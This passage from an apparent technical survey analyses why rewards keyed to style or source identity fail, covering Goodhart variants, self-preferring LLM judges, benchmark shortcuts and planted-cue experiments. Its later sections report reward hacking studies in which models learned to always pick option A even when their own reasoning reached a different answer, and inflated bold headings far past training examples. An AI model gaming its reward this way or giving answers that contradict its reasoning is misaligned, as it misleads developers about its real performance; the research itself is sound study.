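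$$\pi^*(\text{correct} \mid \text{style}) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid \text{style})$$

Overall accuracy is therefore

$$\pi^*(\text{correct}) = \sum_{\text{style}} \pi^*(\text{style})\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid \text{style})$$

Training changes only how often each style appears. At $\beta = 1$ the policy writes 90% of its answers in style S, as the strong source does, but only 40% of its answers are correct. In the pooled data, 76% of S answers and 44% of the others are correct, so a forecast based on that data would have put the policy's accuracy at 73%.

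| $\beta$ | Answers in style S | Correct, style-only reward | Forecast from pooled data | Correct, ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 40% | 47% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 60% | 62% |
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 73% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 40% | 76% | 96% |

This problem cannot be seen in the pooled data because it depends on the link between style and correctness among the policy's own answers. In the next table, only the weak model's accuracy with and without S changes. Its overall accuracy stays at 40%, and it still uses S in 10% of its answers before training.

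| Weak model's accuracy with S | Weak model's accuracy without S | Pooled accuracy with S | Accuracy after training to 90% S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 38% | 78% | 58% |
| 40% | 40% | 76% | 40% |
| 20% | 42% | 74% | 22% |

The pool looks almost the same in each case, with S answers correct about three-quarters of the time. Yet the same reward would improve the first policy, leave the second unchanged and nearly halve the accuracy of the third.

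The link must also hold among answers to the same prompt. A weak model might use numbered steps mostly on easy questions. Its answers with numbered steps would then be correct more often overall, but adding steps to its answers on hard questions would not improve them.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested the equal-odds property in a small simulation with 100 possible actions divided into four blocks, two of which earned the reward. A standard reinforcement learning method kept using both rewarded blocks at every positive penalty strength they tried. Self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct solution, settled on a single block at every strength. According to their theory, this is because self-distillation favors answers that resemble the sampled solution, so it no longer treats two correct answers equally.

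The definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) leads to the same conclusion about the policy's own answers. Under this definition, a reward is a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward on the behavior of the policy that training starts from. In the running example, the correlation between S and correctness is 0.33 in the pooled data but zero among the weak model's answers, so the style-only reward is not a proxy by this definition. The ideal score is a proxy, with a correlation of 0.55 among the weak model's answers. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a more weakly correlated proxy needs a stronger penalty to guarantee an improvement. The table shows that no value of $\beta$ helps when the correlation is zero.

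An ideal reward can lead to the same result if the policy cannot produce more correct answers. At $\beta = 1$, the best such a policy can do is use S 90% of the time and stay at 40% correct. Its average score would rise by 3.52 points, compared with 4.23 for a policy that matched the strong source in both respects. A developer watching the reward would see 83% of the possible gain and might easily conclude that training had worked.

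### Which kind of Goodhart failure this is

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization breaks the link between a measure and a goal. In regressional Goodhart, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the system in a way that destroys the relationship, and in adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals does so.

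A style-only reward fails mainly because style doesn't cause correctness. In the pooled data, the source of an answer affects both. Picking S answers from the pool raises accuracy from 60% to 76% because most of them come from the strong source. Training the weak model to use S changes its style, but the answers still come from the weak model. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher changing students' grades, which doesn't improve their learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the same structure for length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimization then produces longer answers that are no better.

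The causal label is debatable because, in theory, the best policy under a KL penalty only reweights answers that the starting policy could already write. Manheim and Garrabrant would call that selection, and they reserve "causal" for interventions. They conclude that when a regulator overlooks a shared cause and only selects, the result resembles extremal Goodhart, since fixing the shared cause changes the regime. Under either description, 40% of answers should be correct. The causal description is more useful in practice because it implies that a cue correlated with correctness in the policy's own answers would help, while more pairs from the same two sources would not.

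The failure also has a regressional part, since 24% of the S answers in the pool are wrong even before any training. Gao and colleagues work out a simple case in which the measured score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. True quality then rises by a fixed fraction of any gain in the measured score, and this fraction is the same reliability weight that Phelps's employers give to a test score. If this were the only problem, more optimization would always help, but by less than the gain in score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat and recommends Bayes' theorem. But the forecast of 73% came from a Bayesian calculation on the pooled data. That calculation was correct for the pool but didn't hold for a policy that writes all the answers itself.

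The extremal part appears at small values of $\beta$, when the policy's answers no longer resemble anything in the training data. For example, longer answers might be better up to a page and worse after that, while the reward model has seen only shorter ones. Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes under optimization by using a large reward model in place of human judges and training smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimized against the smaller models, the large model's score first rose and then fell. Under their assumptions, regressional Goodhart cannot produce a fall, and they attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart.

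The example doesn't require the policy to have goals of its own, so the adversarial kind isn't needed to explain it. The closest match is what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after the story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. Training also rewards a measure and gets more of it, but the mechanism is still metric manipulation.

The category does not determine how bad the outcome is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when over-optimizing a measure is useless for the goal and strong when it does harm. The style-only policy that stays at 40% shows the weak version, while the policy that drops to 22% and the one that copies the strong source's mistakes on riddles show the strong version. Laidlaw and colleagues count a policy as reward hacking only if its true reward falls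 below that of the starting policy, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same threshold. This threshold may be too lenient for developers, since it excludes the policy that stays at 40% even after a long training run.

### When a cue survives optimization

Michael Spence's 1973 paper "Job Market Signaling" studies a similar problem in hiring, where employers can see an applicant's schooling but not their ability. Schooling distinguishes able applicants only if it costs them less than it costs others. Suppose a diploma adds $100,000 to lifetime pay, and getting it costs an able applicant the equivalent of $60,000 in effort and a less able one $150,000. Only able applicants will get the diploma, so employers can rely on it even if the schooling teaches nothing. If it cost everyone $60,000, everyone would get it and employers would learn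 nothing from it.

To produce a feature more often, a policy must incur a KL penalty and overcome any difficulty in learning the feature. Raising the share of answers in style S from 10% to 90% gives a KL divergence of 1.76 nats from the starting policy (nats are the units when KL is computed with natural logarithms). This divergence is the same whether the answers are right or wrong, so S fails Spence's condition.

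*Strategic Classification* (2015) treats the problem as a two-player game. One player chooses a classifier, and the other then changes its own features, with some effort, to get a better result. In experiments on real data, a classifier designed for this response was more accurate than a standard one even when only a little gaming occurred. Training a policy against a fixed reward model has the same order of moves. But the method needs an estimate of how much effort each change takes, and it is hard to know in advance which features a language model will acquire easily.

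A cue that takes effort to produce is not always reliable, since people can spend that effort on the cue itself. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes gaming, which changes the prediction but not the quality it is meant to predict, from improvement, which changes the quality itself. In an example from *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020), a student who studies for a test raises both the score and the knowledge behind it.

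Answers contain cues of both types. Putting the final number in bold is pure gaming, since any number can be bold. Writing out a calculation before the result may be an improvement, because a language model writes in order and can use earlier steps to get later ones right. The same calculation placed after the result cannot change it. Code that passes thorough tests is close to the ideal cue, since a policy can hardly produce it without solving the problem. If the weak model's S answers were always correct, the style-only reward would take the policy from 40% to 93% correct at $\beta = 1$.

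Such cues are hard to identify from preference data. According to *Gaming Helps!*, earlier work showed that designing incentives for real improvement is at least as hard as causal inference. A developer who wants to know whether numbered steps help has to change how often the policy uses them and check whether its answers get better. The decision-maker in *Gaming Helps!* similarly uses people's responses to find out which features matter.

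A second way to keep a cue informative is to rely on it less. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) describes how people manipulate their data more when a decision responds more strongly to it, which makes the data less informative. A decision-maker can therefore gain by committing in advance to give the data less weight than seems justified.

In the running example, raising accuracy from 40% to 80% without changing the style moves the policy only 0.33 nats from its starting point. If the developer allows exactly that distance, the best policy under the ideal score reaches only 57% accuracy, because 82% of the distance goes into raising the share of S answers from 10% to 38%. With a reward that ignored style, the policy would reach 80%. The ideal score is a worse reward when the policy can move only a short way because it is better at telling the two sources apart.

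Repeated manipulation can make a signal worthless. In *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (2020), Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues model an investor who watches a noisy measure of a firm's performance that the firm can secretly inflate at a cost. As both sides become very patient, the investor learns nothing useful from the measure. Expected performance often spikes just before the investor pulls out, which is a reason not to be reassured by a steep rise in reward.

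### Limits of the theory

The density-ratio theorem describes a reward model trained on unlimited data. Long answers almost never repeat, so a real reward model cannot rely on counts of how often each source writes a given answer. It has to generalize from features, some of which are much easier to extract than others. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' reward models did barely better than chance. Adding data beyond that improved the true quality of the optimized policy.

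Fang and colleagues prove that optimizing against a reward model's score can badly distort a policy even if the score has a tiny average error on the strong source's own outputs. The error only has to fall on tokens that the strong source hardly ever writes. For instance, suppose the strong source picks a token from a certain set once in a million times, and the score for that set is about 14 points too high. The root-mean-square error is then only about 0.014 points, but a policy that multiplies the strong source's probabilities by the exponential of this score would pick those tokens about half of the time.

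To fix this, Fang and colleagues set a hard limit on how far the training target may move from the strong source at each token. With a limit of 1 nat, the share of such tokens could be at most 12%. Their student's average score fell from 47.2 to 43.3 without the limit and to 34.2 without extrapolation, so going past the strong source helped when it was limited.

Training also stops well before the theoretical optimum. Ma and colleagues use a KL coefficient of 0.001. With $\beta = 0.001$, the formula would raise the density ratio to the thousandth power, and the policy would almost always give the highest-scoring answer. (Their training method also rescales the rewards, so their coefficient is not exactly $\beta$.) Their main run ended after 748 updates. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect on true quality as stopping early. If training ends before the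 optimum, the outcome depends on which features the policy learns first, which the closed-form solution does not describe.

The most serious limit is what the policy can produce. A weak model that is right 40% of the time may be right on nearly every attempt at 40% of the questions and almost never right on the others. Suppose that on a hard question it writes the correct answer once in 1,000 attempts, while the strong source succeeds two times out of three. Under the formula, the policy at $\beta = 1$ will also succeed two times out of three. But training can only reinforce answers that the policy writes. If it writes eight answers to each prompt, as in Ma and colleagues' setup, fewer than 1% of these groups will contain a correct one. If it uses S in 10% of its answers, 57% of the groups will contain an answer in style S, so the policy would get many more chances to learn the style than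 the solution.

In the distillation experiments, students scored well below their teachers. With the hard limit in place, Fang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter student scored 47.2 in the main comparison, while its 8-billion-parameter teacher scored 77.8. Yang and colleagues used extrapolation to distill a 30-billion-parameter teacher that scored 59.7 into a 1.7-billion-parameter student, which scored 25.4. Both groups used the teacher's actual probabilities, so errors in a learned reward model cannot explain the gap.

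## Measurements of how often the stronger model's answer is better

The success rates in the running example are invented, but researchers can measure real ones without training a policy. They collect answers from several models and score them with an answer key or a judge. The results show how often the stronger model's answer is better on actual prompts, and how much judges and reward models favor an answer because of which model wrote it.

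### Labels based on model size

Geng and colleagues paired responses from the Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and always labeled the larger model's response as better. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of these labels.

Human readers might agree with the size labels less often than GPT-4o does. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. If that rate also held for GPT-4o on these pairs, and its disagreements with people were independent of its disagreements with the size labels, people would prefer the larger model's answer in only 59% of pairs. Without the independence assumption, the share could be anywhere from about 46% to 85%.

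The two models' benchmark scores provide a rough check that doesn't require a judge. On the competition problems in MATH, the larger model scored 63.1% and the smaller one 41.6%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the larger model would be right in 71% of the pairs with exactly one correct answer. On the easier GSM8K problems, the scores were 77.7% and 66.2%, which gives 64%. On the factual questions in PopQA, they were 15.7% and 15.4%, which gives 51%. Sibling models probably fail on many of the same questions, which would raise all three figures, but the PopQA figure would rise very little unless the two models answered almost exactly the same questions correctly. A size label can therefore be fairly reliable on mathematics but close to chance on trivia, a difference that an average of 80.5% doesn't show.

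An agreement rate also counts shared mistakes as successes. If the larger model writes more polished answers and GPT-4o favors polish, the label and GPT-4o's verdict will both favor the polished answer even when it is wrong. Detecting such cases requires a ground truth that doesn't depend on style.

### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers: 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, and the programming tasks in MBPP+, where running the code shows whether it works. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each judged their own answers against those of seven other models, which ranged from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o.

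The prompt did not reveal which model wrote each answer. Because judges tend to favor an answer for its position, each judge saw every pair in both orders. If it picked a different answer each time, the pair counted as a tie.

The paper defines two ratios, both of which use only pairs with exactly one correct answer:

$$\text{legitimate ratio} = \frac{\text{pairs where the judge prefers its own answer and is right}}{\text{pairs where the judge prefers its own answer}}$$

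$$\text{harmful ratio} = \frac{\text{pairs where the judge prefers its own answer and is wrong}}{\text{pairs where the judge's own answer is wrong}}$$

Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest model among the judges, had a legitimate ratio of 96.57% on MATH500 (the average in the paper's full results is 97.3%), so when it preferred its own answer, it was nearly always right. But its harmful ratio was 86%, so when its own answer was the wrong one, it usually preferred that answer anyway.

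Both percentages can be true because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one in such a pair. The following counts are invented to match them.

| | Judge prefers its own answer | Judge does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own answer is correct | 1,211 | 39 | 1,250 |
| Its own answer is wrong | 43 | 7 | 50 |

The legitimate ratio is 1,211 out of 1,254, or 96.57%, and the harmful ratio is 43 out of 50, or 86%. The 43 errors lower the legitimate ratio only slightly because the judge's own answer is correct 25 times as often as it is wrong.

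A judge that always chose its own answer would have a legitimate ratio of 1,250 out of 1,300, or 96.2%. A ratio of 96.57% is therefore weak evidence that the judge checks anything. The harmful ratio is more informative, because a judge that always chose its own answer would score 100% on it and one that checked perfectly would score zero.

Among the eleven judges, those that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tests. They also had higher harmful ratios on MATH500 and MMLU, though less clearly on MBPP+. Part of this pattern might come from how the study counts ties. When a weak judge's verdict flips with the order of the answers, the study records a tie, which lowers the judge's harmful ratio even though it has not recognized its mistake.

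The 86% is also an unweighted average over seven opponents, some of which rarely beat the judge. Against the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, the published rates imply that Qwen's answer was wrong in only about 1% of the pairs with one correct answer. Qwen preferred its own answer in every pair it got wrong. Its harmful ratio was 53% on MATH500 and 21% on MMLU against GPT-4o, but 100% on both against the smallest Llama.

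A judge that goes by how capable an answer looks would produce this pattern, since GPT-4o's correct answers look capable and a tiny model's often do not. But on multiple-choice questions, a tiny model sometimes guesses the right letter and gives poor reasons for it, and a judge could reasonably find that answer unconvincing.

In these tests the judge gave its verdict as a single token, without reasoning first. Chen and colleagues also let some judges reason before answering, and tested versions of the same models that DeepSeek had further trained to produce long reasoning. The harmful ratio on MATH500 fell in each case shown here.

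| Judge | Immediate verdict | Some reasoning first | Version trained for long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60% | 27% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71% | 56% | 35% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34% | 21% | 18% |

A judge that works through the problem has evidence about the answer itself, so it needs to rely less on how the answer looks. The improvement was smaller on MMLU, where reasoning can't supply a fact that the judge doesn't know. The last column is harder to interpret because the retrained models judged their own answers and so faced a different set of mistakes. Chen and colleagues did not include the 72-billion-parameter model in this test.

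### Bias toward oneself or trouble with the question

In an earlier study of self-preference, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported in 2024 that language models favored their own news summaries, and that models better at recognizing their own text favored it more. A summary has no answer key, so a model might prefer its own summaries simply because they are better.

Even with an answer key, a high harmful ratio may mean either that the judge favors its own writing or that it can't recognize the right answer to a question it got wrong, whoever wrote that answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations with a control. They took pairs in which the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse, and asked the judge again.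 A judge that favors its own writing should give its own bad answer a higher probability of winning than it gives the substitute.

They repeated four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, leaving 10.4% that might be specific to the judge's own writing. The result for news summaries reversed. GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries about a 48% chance of winning, about 20 percentage points lower than it gave other models' inferior summaries.

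Some self-preference remained in larger models. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers on MATH500 an average probability of 54%, which was 20 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. The difference is statistically significant but comes from only 20 examples. On MMLU, with 50 examples, the excess was 19 points. Reasoning before the verdict did not reliably reduce this excess, and sometimes increased it in Qwen models. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that reasoning reduces bad verdicts, since a judge can make fewer mistakes overall while the remaining ones favor its own answers more.

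The control may miss flaws that matter when the judge is used as a reward. A judge that favors any confident, well-formatted answer would treat its own wrong answer and a similar-looking substitute alike, so the control would show no self-preference even though the judge would still reward wrong answers. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B gave other models' wrong answers about a 34% chance of beating the correct one, and a policy could exploit that weakness as easily as a bias toward Qwen's own writing.

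### Favoring related models

A reward model can retain a preference for the writing of the language model it was built from. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected eight models' answers to 977 prompts and scored them with reward models built on Qwen, Llama and Tülu models. They compared how each reward model ranked the eight answers, because different reward models use different scales.

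Each group of reward models ranked answers from its own base model, or from a close relative, slightly higher than the other groups did. The eight models' answers may well have differed in quality, but that can't explain why the rankings disagreed, because every reward model ranked the same answers. The pattern persisted when the researchers separated the reward models by training data, although training on preference data associated with Tülu also raised the ranking of Tülu's answers.

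A judge can show a similar preference for models trained on its own writing. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two smaller models to imitate each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the resulting students against one another. The students in this main experiment received no preference training.

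Their leakage score takes the win rate a student gets from its own teacher, subtracts the average of that rate and the one it gets from the other student's teacher, and divides the difference by that average. The result is then averaged over both students. For example, if each teacher gave its own student 64% of the wins and the other student 36%, the score would be 28%.

| Pair of teachers | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
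|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the large scores involve Gemini, so judging one's own students doesn't automatically produce leakage. Leakage may depend on how much the two teachers' habits differ. As in the test of reward models, both judges scored the same answers, so differences in answer quality can't explain their disagreement. It could still reflect a legitimate difference in standards. If one teacher favors thorough answers and another favors brief ones, each will pass that preference on to its students and then score them higher for it. Li and colleagues found the effect mainly on subjective questions, which fits this explanation and a bias toward familiar style equally well.

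Li and colleagues found the most leakage in the smallest students in each model family they tested. They suggest that small models may mostly pick up features that recur throughout the data, such as format. This would match the concern that a policy can learn a strong source's style more easily than its correctness, but the leakage score alone cannot confirm it.

### Why held-out accuracy can miss reliance on the source

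Developers usually test a reward model on held-out pairs. If those pairs come from the same two models as the training pairs and carry source labels, the test rewards the shortcut it should detect. The table below shows how misleading this test can be in the running example. The second column gives accuracy on held-out source labels. The third and last columns give accuracy on pairs with exactly one correct answer, with the third covering strong-weak pairs and the last covering pairs in which the same model wrote both answers.

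| Judge | Agrees with source labels | Picks the correct answer, two sources | Picks the correct answer, one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes the source perfectly | 100% | 85.7% | 50% |
| Sees only style S | 90% | 78.6% | 50% |
| Checks answers, right 70% of the time | 58% | 70% | 70% |
| Checks answers perfectly | 70% | 100% | 100% |

The perfect checker agrees with only 70% of the source labels. In 44% of strong-weak pairs, both answers are right or both are wrong, so it picks at random. In another 8%, only the weak model is right, so the label is wrong. A developer who chose the reward model with the highest held-out accuracy would reject the perfect checker for one that can't distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one by the same model.

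In real training data, accuracy depends on how developers build the pairs. Curci and colleagues compared pairs from two fixed models with judge-labeled pairs from a pool of models, and found that the accuracy of the policy's implicit reward differed by about 27% between the two kinds of data. The accuracies should have been about equal if the policy had learned the same preference from both, so the gap suggests that it learned something other than quality from at least one of them.

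Public benchmarks can have the same weakness. In one easy subset of the original 2024 RewardBench, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred answers and the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca wrote the rejected ones. In its mathematics subset, people wrote the preferred solutions and a language model wrote the rejected ones. Sunghwan Kim and colleagues criticized this pairing when they introduced their RewardMATH benchmark later that year. A reward model could do well on such pairs by distinguishing human writing from machine writing, without evaluating the mathematics.

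Using answers from different models is a problem only if knowing which model wrote an answer helps predict the label. Malik and colleagues tested two versions of the factual questions in their new benchmark. One version took all the answers to a prompt from a single model, and the other drew them at random from a mixed pool. The two versions were about equally hard, and reward models' scores on them were highly correlated. The pool contained accurate and inaccurate answers from many models, so recognizing which model wrote an answer probably helped little.

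For prompts with a precise instruction, such as avoiding a certain letter, all four answers had to come from the same model. Otherwise, a strong model might give an excellent answer that broke the rule while a weak model gave a poor answer that followed it, and it would be unclear which should win.

Two other benchmarks from 2024 also compare answers from the same model. JudgeBench pairs a correct and an incorrect answer that one model gave to the same hard question. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote most of the preferred and rejected answers, in versions that differ in length and formatting. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores of several reward models and judges on both RewardBench and RM-Bench.

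| Reward model or judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4% | 67.7% |
| SteerLM-RM-70B | 88.8% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 72.5% |
| JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B | 82.2% | 74.4% |

Among the 16 systems in the full comparison, SteerLM-RM-70B ranks second on RewardBench and last on RM-Bench, where it barely beats guessing. RM-Bench's subtler errors may explain some of the drop in score, so we can't tell from the table how much of SteerLM's success on RewardBench came from style or source cues. The change in ranking is harder to attribute to difficulty alone than the drop in score.

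Malik and colleagues' published scores on RewardBench and RM-Bench have a correlation of about 0.69 across 14 of their reward models. Including three more models raises the correlation to 0.98, which seems to contradict the evidence above. But those three were deliberately made bad by training on reversed labels, and their extreme scores inflate the figure.

Answers from the same model can still contain cues to which one is correct. For some of their factual questions, Malik and colleagues instructed models to insert subtle errors. Reward models detected these errors more easily than natural ones, perhaps because inserting an error deliberately leaves other traces in the answer. A single model's style may also vary with correctness, for example if its incorrect answers tend to be longer.

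*UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for surface features that predict the label in RewardBench 2. Markdown headers predicted the label for factual questions, and teacher-like openings predicted it for mathematics. In the safety subset, every answer with certain apologetic refusal phrases was the preferred one. Refusing is often the right response to a harmful request, so those phrases partly reflect the substance of the answer. The search did not use a reward model, so it identified features that a reward model could rely on but did not test whether any reward model does.

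Within-source accuracy, measured on pairs of answers from the same model, is most useful when the wrong answers are natural mistakes and the test varies layout and length independently of correctness. A reward model that scores near 50% on such pairs, but much higher on pairs with one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, is probably relying on which model wrote the answer.

### Accuracy on fixed answers and results after training

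Tests on fixed answers can show whether a stronger model is better on a given kind of prompt, and whether a reward model can pick the better answer when the identity of the source model is not a clue. But they cannot show which answers a policy will move toward once it is trained to score highly. A few studies have measured reward models' accuracy and then trained policies with the same reward models.

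Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models in two ways. In best-of-16 sampling, the reward model picked one of 16 answers that the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model had written. In the other experiment, they trained the same Tülu model to raise the reward, using the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. Before this training, the Tülu model averaged 54.1 on nine tests of ability.

| Reward models | Score on RewardBench 2 | Policy's score after PPO |
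|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tülu and trained on matching prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Five with a different base model or different training prompts | 65.6 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 58.5 |
| Three deliberately poor ones | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

A very inaccurate reward model harmed the policy, but among the nine matched models, extra accuracy made almost no difference above a score of about 50. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, improved the policy by only 0.4 points, while one of the deliberately poor reward models, which scored 42.0, improved it by 2.3.

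The most accurate reward model did best at choosing among 16 finished answers. Because one model wrote all 16, this is a practical test of within-source accuracy. Across a larger set of 113 reward models, benchmark scores and best-of-16 results had a correlation of 0.87. However, success at choosing answers did not carry over to training.

Malik and colleagues attribute the gap to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. The top-scoring reward model was trained from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy came from separate training of the same original Llama model. The reward model's preference for Llama-like answers might have contributed, but the experiment did not isolate this. Preference Proxy Evaluations, a 2024 benchmark by Evan Frick and colleagues, has a part made up of correct and incorrect answers to questions from five established tests. The same reward model also scored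 highest on that part, so its scores did not predict the problem either.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found a similar gap in creative writing. Its reward models were language models that compared two stories and wrote a verdict, either immediately or after reasoning. A larger model, trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes, provided the reference judgments. At every size, the judges that reasoned first were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating from the reference model.

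This comparison alone doesn't show that reasoning made the rewards worse, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The reference model also gave immediate verdicts, so it may have shared some preferences with the judges that did well. When a different language model compared 80 pairs of outputs, it chose the one from the policy trained with the immediate judge in 42 of them, close to half.

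A second experiment avoids some of these difficulties by comparing successive versions of a single reasoning judge. The judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% to 82.3% late in its training, yet the reference model rated the policy trained with the earlier version higher. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and ended at 501. The judge's accuracy on the original stories stayed the same during that run, because neither the judge nor the stories had changed.

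High ratings could also hide a loss of variety. In one run with an immediate judge, 94% of the stories the policy wrote at its peak had the same opening line. The judge had learned from stories by many people, and its accuracy on those stories did not show how it would score thousands that all began alike.

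## Experiments that plant a cue and then optimize

The judges in the creative-writing experiments learned from ordinary data, so it is hard to say which of their preferences caused a policy to go wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a cue. They pick a feature, arrange for it to predict the reward, and compare a model trained with the cue to one trained without it.

### Correct rewards and a shortcut

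In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions. In the biased training set, the correct answer was always option A. The unbiased set had the same questions, with the correct answer in varying positions. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on one set or the other, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the correct letter and the required format. Every reward in the biased training was accurate, but a model could earn full reward either by solving the problems or by always choosing A.

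The test had 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions. Llama 3.1 8B got 82% of them right after unbiased training and 31% after biased training, and the share of questions on which it chose A rose from 26% to 94%. Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from about 67% right to 26%, close to the score from always choosing A. The sampling error with 135 questions is about plus or minus eight percentage points, much too small to explain these drops.

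The biased models could often still do the mathematics. They wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option, both in the test and in the last stage of training, when the reward ignored the reasoning. On one question, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another (option D), then chose $3 (option A). The table shows the share of all test questions on which a model's reasoning reached the correct answer but the model chose a wrong option. A program checked the final number in the reasoning, and a language model judged whether the reasoning supported the correct solution.

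| Model | Program, unbiased training | Program, biased training | Judge, unbiased training | Judge, biased training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 2.2% | 29.1% |

The two methods give very different rates for Qwen2.5-3B, so the exact rate is uncertain, but both show a large increase in the three models that came to rely on the shortcut.

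The larger Qwen models mostly did not adopt the shortcut and kept their high accuracy. One possible reason is that a model that already solves nearly every problem has little reward left to gain by choosing A. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B was also good at these problems and still adopted the shortcut. The training schedule probably also encouraged the shortcut, because models gave only a letter in the first stage, and most models solve such problems less reliably without writing out the steps.

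Mishra and colleagues then trained the biased models for 200 more steps on the unbiased questions. By the judge's count, mismatches between reasoning and answer fell to 0.7% in Qwen2.5-3B but only to 25.4% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The habit also appeared outside mathematics. On 50 MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 27% of the time after unbiased training and 77% after biased training. Two of its three runs still chose A about 84% of the time after the extra training. These estimates are imprecise with only 50 questions, but a developer who checked only mathematics scores could miss a change this large.

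During the biased training, choosing A was always correct. The cue therefore tracked correctness among the policy's own answers, which the style-only reward in the running example does not, and it stopped doing so only when the questions changed. Such a cue is safe to reward only if it will keep tracking correctness on new prompts.

### Three bold headings instead of two

A policy can also exaggerate a planted style far beyond its training examples. Geng and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for answers with an exact number of bold section headings, then trained the same model on pairs of these answers. Before this training, the model wrote an average of 5.9 bold sections when a prompt asked for them without giving a number.

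| Training | Headings in preferred answer | Headings in rejected answer | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| Imitating the preferred answers | 3 | – | 4.4 |

The reversed and equal pairs rule out the possibility that DPO simply adds headings. As the theory predicts for a small $\beta$, the policy went well past the preferred answers. (Geng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 5 or 10, but their loss divides by the length of the answer, so for 300 tokens this is equivalent to about 0.02 or 0.03.)

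In the printed example, the number of headings rises from 5 to 89 and nearly every word is bold, which makes the answer almost unreadable. The figure of 81.1 comes from the best of several settings, so it may not be typical. Still, a developer reading the preferred answers would have found nothing excessive, because those answers contained fewer headings than the model already wrote. The same could happen with a strong source that uses only slightly more bold text than the weak one, although real answers also differ in other ways that optimization could amplify instead.

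### A format preference from a few hundred pairs

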